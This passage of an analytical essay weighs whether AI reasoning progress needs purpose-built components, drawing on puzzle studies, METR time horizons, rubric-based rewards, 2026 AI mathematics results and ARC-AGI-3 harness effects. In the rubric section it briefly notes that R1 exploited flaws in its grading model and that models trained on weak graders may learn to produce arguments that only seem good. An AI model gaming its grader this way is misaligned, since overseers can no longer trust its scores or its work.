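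Larger models were no less prone to this, but Qwen3's reasoning models avoided it. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct answer instead of the likeliest continuation. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped ordinary models, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Developers can therefore fix at least this weakness without adding a thought assessor.

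The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few words. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Taking a majority vote among many short answers helped only marginally.

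In February 2025 Harth conceded that models might go from 4 dependent steps to 1,000 in two years. GPT-5 passed 2,000 on this task the same year. But these steps are about as easy as steps can be, since the model always knows what to do next. They also don't strictly depend on each other, because a model can add up different parts of the list separately. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is in theory parallel. Tracking shuffled cups would be a stricter test.

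One result slightly favours specialised design. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism intended for long texts, outperformed larger models that use only standard attention.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

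Models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi well with a few disks, but their success rate fell to almost zero at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near that point they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities and might be facing a fundamental barrier.

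The failures were also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The model rarely got past the fourth move in this puzzle.

Lawsen replied that the experiments were flawed. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where Apple tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple marked the models wrong for not solving them. This error doesn't explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which has an 11-move solution.

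Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 or 13 disks fits within the limit of 64,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at eight. An earlier version of the reply gave a much lower maximum number of disks because it assumed that models wrote out all the moves so far at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen argued instead that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

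Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing it shows that a model can describe the method, but Apple had found that models failed to carry it out even when the prompt included it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

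In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. That can take up to 200 moves, yet the model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the Tower of Hanoi failures to slips in execution, since the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong. This explanation fits Apple's finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help, and it suggests that the limit will rise as models become more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps on the running total, close to the 127 moves that seven disks require. If the two tasks are about equally hard per step, GPT-5's 2,176 steps would be enough for eleven disks.

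### Do agents have a half-life?

Puzzles and running totals are much simpler than real work. METR's tasks, which include software engineering and cybersecurity, are more realistic. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple rule fits METR's early results fairly well. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

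The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It should succeed 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. By this rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, should have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. If the rule is right, agents probably fail at long tasks because these contain many parts that must all succeed, and because agents seldom recover from a mistake.

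People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so the rule predicts a success rate of about 0.4%, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the result could come from combining people of different ability, since the more able would account for most successes on long tasks.

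Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $s$ sets the scale. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of $k$ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every stage of a task, but the agents' $k$ had changed little over the years, so their failure rate didn't fall any faster as the task went on. Estimates at high success rates are also very uncertain, since two curves that fit the data about equally well gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20.

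However, the failure rate can appear to fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose agents have a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a constant 1% chance on the other half. Overall success is 74.5% on one-hour tasks, 61.5% on two-hour tasks, 45.3% on ten-hour tasks and 44.8% on eleven-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to fall from 25.5% in the first hour to about 1% in the eleventh, although it never changes within any task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

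Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixtures can produce the curves researchers had taken as evidence of falling failure rates. The same problem affects the comparison between agents and people, so the lower human value of $k$ is weak evidence that people recover better from errors.

Zhao's solution is to run the same agent on the same task more than once. In the example, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed is the average of 25% and 98%, or 61.5%. That equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, as it should whenever the failure rate within each task is constant. If two one-hour runs both succeed more often than a single run on a two-hour task does, the failure rate is rising within tasks, and if they do so less often, it is falling.

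Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no clear case of a falling rate. The rate seemed to rise for all five frontier models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5. In the second release, nine of ten frontier models showed the same pattern when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard problems as short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data.

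A rising rate could mean that an agent's errors compound, or that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at different points, and insert errors to see whether the agents recover. Sinha and colleagues did something close to this with the running total, but METR's data include each task at only one length.

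## Whether the gains reach judgement and new concepts

A program can check the answers to nearly every task discussed so far, from running totals to METR's software projects. Supporters of specialised design can therefore accept that models will handle ever longer chains of reasoning, and still argue that models improve only on tasks that can be checked automatically. In Harth's terms, models might master type A reasoning (any reasoning in dependent steps) but stay weak at type B, whose results are hard to verify, and type C, the invention of concepts that make a problem easier.

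### Where progress has been fastest

Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that are also marked by a program, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that progress there was slower because models work on the problems without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If so, automatic marking isn't enough to speed up progress, and developers also have to train models on that kind of work.

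OpenAI's internal results don't follow checkability closely either. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Developers can test such code, whereas monitoring a run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. If success depended only on checkability, one might expect agents to do better on the coding tasks. But those tasks may have been harder, and monitoring can also be checked to some extent, because the person doing it usually learns soon afterwards whether an alarm was justified.

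### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also gave models work that no program can mark. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Another was to rate philosophical arguments, which is close to the test of non-formal judgement that Harth proposed in 2025.

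Models were worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain how both findings can be true, but the bar may be lower than the standard an evaluation must meet for a researcher to use it.

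The philosophy result is better evidence for Harth's diagnosis than the design task is. A model might design a poor evaluation because it lacks ideas or because it fails to notice that an idea is bad. Rating arguments that someone else has written requires only judgement, which is where Harth expects models to be weak. The trend on the design task is evidence against the diagnosis, because a model that lacked some essential part shouldn't have moved from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

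That trend is difficult to measure. Suppose one model produces a useful design 10% of the time and its successor 20% of the time. Researchers would need to read about 200 designs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they often disagreed about which designs were useful. Even if staff rejected all 20 designs from a model, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

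OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks that the company's employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. People disagree about why. Real assignments are often vague and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so the gap isn't necessarily due to poor judgement.

### Does mathematics training carry over?

The one-mechanism view holds only if skills learned on checkable problems spread to other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and ordinary instructions. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

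The cause seems to be partly how developers trained them. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of worked solutions. The reinforcement-learning versions also did well in other fields, while the imitation versions often lost general abilities. Imitation changed the network's internal activity and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. This fits the earlier finding that most of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few tokens, because a method that changes little else is less likely to damage what the model already knew.

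Understanding other people is further from mathematics. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires keeping her false belief separate from the facts. GPT-3 passed simple tests like this but failed when a researcher made changes that seem trivial to people. An example of such a change would be making the box out of glass, so that Sally could see the marble inside.

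De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models are much harder to confuse in this way. They used stories with sarcasm, double bluffs and beliefs about other people's beliefs. They also wrote new versions of the altered tests, in case models had seen the published ones in training. They think reasoning models find the right answer more reliably, but probably haven't acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. That resembles the elicitation results in mathematics, although they caution that they couldn't perfectly control the comparisons between models.

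Both studies show skills spreading from one subject to another. But the question about Sally's story has a right answer, and so do most of the problems in Huan's comparison. Neither study shows that the skills also spread to questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Grading by written criteria

Developers can also train models on such questions directly, if they find something to replace the exact check. One option is a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question and a second model decide which criteria each answer met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

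$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about medication earns 6 of 8 points, for a score of 0.75. One that only asks about medication scores 0.25.

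Partial marks also let a model learn from the better of two flawed answers, when an all-or-nothing check would give both the same mark. On HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote the criteria, models trained with the best version of the method scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark.

Whoever writes a rubric makes part of the judgement. A rubric works well when experts can say what makes an answer good, but it can miss whatever they can't put into words, as the doctors' if-then rules did in the 1970s. The model that applies the rubric may also have flaws that the model in training can exploit, as R1 began to do with its grading model. METR's philosophy result suggests a similar problem, because if models rate arguments less well than people do, a model trained on their ratings may learn to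 write arguments that only seem good.

Judging work is often easier than producing it, so a mediocre grader can still improve a writer up to a point. A person who could never write a good novel can usually tell a good one from a terrible one. For the writer to improve much further, the grader would have to improve too, and developers would need some source of feedback on its grades.

### What AI contributed to mathematics in 2026

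Most of the evidence on type C comes from mathematics. AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. These results all count as successes at long reasoning, but they are evidence of type C only if the models invented concepts to reach them.

One of the most surprising results concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of setting $n$ switches to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three switches. There are $2^n$ possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow like $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$ above zero. Better algorithms could make $c$ smaller, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to $n$.

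OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and it counts all solutions exactly while using little memory. An internal model found the proof on October 16, and OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on the same day, with no human input.

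So people contributed little to the central idea, at least in Anthropic's case. It is less clear whether the idea was a new concept. Two companies' models found an algorithm on the same day, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the necessary pieces were already available. This is weak evidence against the idea being new, since calculus was a new concept and Newton and Leibniz developed it independently. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

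OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also supplied the main ideas for a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which had been an open problem for decades. In a network where each link has a weight, such as its length, a minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point without forming a loop and has the lowest total weight. A linear-time algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted the result in November, wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the work, according to the blog of computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Their account establishes that the main ideas came from the model, but original ideas do not always involve new concepts.

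Three other papers on spanning trees from the same month describe different divisions of labour:

- *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) studies how to choose a tree so that no link carries too much traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard. The human researchers then simplified both, partly by replacing one of the algorithm's components with a known tool.
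- For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), the researchers could already find slightly fewer than $k$ trees with the properties they wanted, and asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could do better. After a long exploration, it suggested that all $k$ were possible and proposed an approach. They examined the approach and then built a proof with a very different structure.
- *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) grew partly out of discussions with GPT-6 Astra. It starts from Prim's algorithm, a classic method that builds a tree by repeatedly adding the cheapest link to a new point. Many machines run the method on small parts of the data, and each stops before it could choose a wrong link. The researchers call this "Truncated Prim".

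Truncated Prim shows that the boundary of type C is blurred. It has a name and makes a problem easier, so it meets Harth's definition, but it is a small change to a well-known method. If changes of this size count, models are already contributing to type C work. But Harth's argument is about larger inventions, which save hundreds of steps in many different proofs.

### Known ideas in new combinations

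In several well-known cases, the model seems to have combined ideas that mathematicians already had. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. OpenAI also proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 agents did the work under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the agents' method was similar to one that two human mathematicians had been using.

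Sometimes problems stayed unsolved mainly because of what mathematicians expected. An earlier OpenAI model, built for general reasoning rather than specifically for mathematics, disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thinks mathematicians had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says the experts who analysed the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on it.

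These cases count against the idea that progress at the frontier always requires new concepts. If models can get this far by trying combinations of old ones for longer and more widely than people do, type C may be less of a bottleneck than Harth expected. A supporter of specialised design can reply that only a limited number of problems can be solved this way, and that models will slow down once they have used up the combinations within reach. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of ideas, so that could take a long time.

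### The Riemann hypothesis

Many researchers had assumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require new theories. The hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did build on extensive earlier research to raise the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a full proof that he had developed with Claude.

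*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing which avenues to explore and Claude proposing and developing arguments. *Mathematician Claims to Have Cracked Math's Holy Grail Using AI* (PopCrush) reports that Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two mathematical ideas. *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* (Newsbricks) adds that the approach resembled one from a simpler mathematical setting, and that some of Claude's contributions went beyond Alpöge's expertise. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. So at least some of the strategy came from a person who had spent years preparing for the problem, and the model produced much of what followed.

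Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients", unlike the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. His Oxford colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says mathematicians know that it is correct but do not yet know what it is. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to release it.

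A good concept shortens the reasoning that uses it, so a shorter proof is one possible sign of new concepts. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to thezvi. If Claude did this by finding general ideas that cover thousands of special cases, it did something very close to type C. But it could also have shortened the proof by removing repetition and dead ends, or by replacing long passages with results that other people had already put into Lean.

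Mathematicians can check the code for new concepts. A new concept would probably appear as a definition that many later steps use and that has no equivalent in the literature. They could then test whether it helps with problems it wasn't designed for. One hint that the ideas are general is that Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much wider family of functions. Keating calls that version "vastly more important".

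### What a proof checker can't judge

In mathematics, Lean can check a model's work almost perfectly. As the earlier ten-step example showed, such checking can raise the success rate sharply without improving the model's ideas. The results of autumn 2026 are roughly what one would expect if models are excellent at producing ideas and an outside program checks them, so they are compatible with Harth's claim that models lack a good assessor of their own.

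But Lean can only check whether a step is valid, not whether it is worth taking, and most valid steps don't help to finish the proof. Suppose a proof involves 100 decisions about direction, each between two options that look equally valid, and only one sequence of choices works. A model choosing blindly would face $2^{100}$ possible routes, or about $10^{30}$. To finish a proof of this size, Claude must have been able to judge, to some extent, which unfinished arguments were promising, even though Alpöge supplied part of the direction. That is a form of type B reasoning, since it is hard to verify that an approach is promising before it has worked.

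So models have probably gained some type B ability within mathematics, where a completed proof shows which earlier judgements were good. Developers can reward finished proofs and, over many attempts, strengthen the habits that led to them. Models do worse in philosophy, where nothing confirms a judgement in this way. This could be because the judgement they acquire in mathematics doesn't carry over, or only because developers have had less feedback to train them with.

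People also chose the targets. The Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with exact statements, and generations of researchers had already established their importance. Mathematicians distinguish solving such problems from theory building, which means creating frameworks that explain why statements are true and suggest what to ask next. For example, someone had to invent negative numbers before anyone could ask a calculator to subtract three from two. The spanning-tree theorem comes a little closer to theory building, because GPT-6 Astra suggested a stronger result than the researchers had, but they had asked it to look for one.

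Outside mathematics, it can take years to learn whether a concept is useful. No program could have confirmed that dietary fibre was a useful concept on the day someone proposed it. Researchers had to use it, find that it predicted something about health, and keep it because it was more helpful than a list of molecules. Testing models on type C work of this kind would mean letting them propose concepts in a young or confused field and waiting to see which ones researchers keep using without knowing where they came from.

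## How purpose-built systems compare with general models

If hard reasoning needs purpose-built parts, systems with them should beat general models at the same task and stay ahead. Developers have tried both kinds of system on olympiad mathematics and several kinds of puzzle, with very different results.

### Two olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two purpose-built systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, missed a gold medal by one point, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A year later, two general reasoning models achieved gold-medal scores.

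| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Time | From under a minute to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Method | Formal language and search | Ordinary language | Ordinary language, no tools |
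| Markers | Two prominent mathematicians | Official coordinators | Three former medallists |

In 2024, people had to translate the contest problems into formal language before AlphaProof could work on them. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning method earlier used to master chess and Go. It searches through possible proof steps in Lean, which checks them, and the language model is trained on every proof it completes. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems before the contest. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals.

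AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives facts about a diagram. For the geometry problem, it added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

Gemini Deep Think worked without the translation or the outside checker. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that it worked from the official problem statements and explored several possible solutions in parallel before combining them. OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules but did not officially enter the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad* identifies who marked its answers. Both models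 failed only on the sixth problem, which 6 of the 630 contestants solved completely, as the blogger Simon Willison notes.

The problems differed between the two years, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The label "general" also needs some qualification, because Google gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that, two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level at a university programming contest, solving 10 of 12 problems. This makes it less likely that the mathematical preparation explains all of Gemini's olympiad performance. AlphaProof also had a language model at its core, so the comparison is between two ways of using a language model.

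Even so, the 2025 models worked without the parts that looked most specialised. A proof with a serious error earns few points, and neither model had Lean to find such errors. Both models must have avoided or caught nearly all of them in five long proofs, so a language model can do a good deal of its own checking at this level.

### Small networks and hard Sudoku

Purpose-built systems easily beat general models on Sudoku. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles so difficult that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. The average for another recent benchmark is 0.45. The paper's model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and solved 55% of the puzzles after training on 1,000 examples. DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 solved none.

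Wang and colleagues modelled HRM on the brain, which they say processes information at several speeds. A fast module takes several steps on the details, then a slow module updates the overall plan, and the fast module starts again from the new plan. After a few cycles, the network produces a draft answer. It feeds its internal state back in to improve the draft, up to 16 times. Altogether, a puzzle can pass through 384 layers of computation without the network generating any text.

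The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does better with a much simpler design. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network that keeps a draft answer and working notes, both as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process. With 5 million parameters, it solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

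Tests of the individual parts give little support to HRM's brain-inspired design. Replacing TRM's single network with two separate ones, as in HRM, lowered its score from 87.4% to 82.4%. MIT's Poggio Lab reported that running eight identical layers repeatedly worked about as well on Sudoku as HRM's two alternating modules.

ARC Prize tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Repeated revision had a much larger effect. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came from revising during training.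 A network trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one round.

Some details of the design matter, and the best choice can depend on the puzzle. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's draft and notes into one list, its Sudoku score fell to 71.9%. Replacing attention, the part of a transformer that relates positions to one another, with a simpler layer raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. But that version solved no mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3%.

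These networks are narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a version of HRM trained on ordinary 9×9 Sudoku solved 63.5% of 9×9 puzzles but none of the much easier 4×4 ones, and couldn't process a 16×16 grid at all. On ARC-AGI, HRM identifies each puzzle by a label that it must have seen in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without being retrained.

### What the zeros mean

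*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) interprets the language models' zero scores as evidence for specialised design. Even R1's 671 billion parameters didn't help, so pretraining alone doesn't seem to produce the ability to work through many interlocking constraints.

The comparison was uneven. The small networks were trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each reshuffled up to 1,000 times, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the language models without this training. But training alone doesn't explain the gap, because an ordinary eight-layer transformer with the same training as HRM also scored zero, and reached only 16.9% with 3.8 million examples. The puzzles seem to require a long series of revisions, which HRM makes internally and a reasoning model has to write out. An answer fails if any of its 81 digits is wrong.

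Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested the language models Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026, and none of them solved any. In October they tried newer models on 50 puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an answer to 36, GPT-6.1 Sol to 39 and GPT-6 Astra to 44. Some of those answers may be wrong, so GPT-6 Astra solved at most 88%.

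Davis and colleagues' own network has 800,000 parameters and solved 99.999% of 422,786 puzzles. It keeps a list of candidate digits for each empty cell, and each pass deletes those it predicts are wrong. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, the network guesses a digit and continues, starting over if it detects a contradiction. It gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million runs. This network, too, depends on repetition, since its accuracy fell to 48% when it ran its layers once per step instead of 16 times.

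On this task, specialised systems have kept their lead for well over a year with a tiny fraction of the parameters. This is evidence that some computations need far fewer parameters in a network built for them. It is weaker evidence that general intelligence needs such a network, because a conventional program can solve all of these puzzles. Writing that program is a common student exercise, and a language model that can run code does not need to solve the puzzles without it.

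### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. Ordinary people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 50% doesn't mean that the model finished half the games.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both tests used the same network, so the gap comes from the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it things like tools, memory or several roles.

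ARC Prize had found a similar gap for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, which was also faster and cheaper.

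OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move. It still had a list of its past moves and some short notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

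Preserving hidden reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites ARC Prize results in which GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, against 35.2% in the standard one. The model would have little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the better handling of the game's history was probably important too.

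ARC Prize wants to compare all models on the same terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. But the people who set the human baseline remembered their thinking from one move to the next. The adapted setup gives models that ability back and contains no knowledge of the games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

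The standard score still measures a real weakness, because a model choosing notes must judge what it will need later. But this weakness has shrunk quickly without a new memory component. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%.

GPT-6 Astra also did things that critics of language models had thought would need another kind of system. It recorded the games' objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, which ARC Prize calls a symbolic world model. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for one maze game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

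### Where the checker comes from

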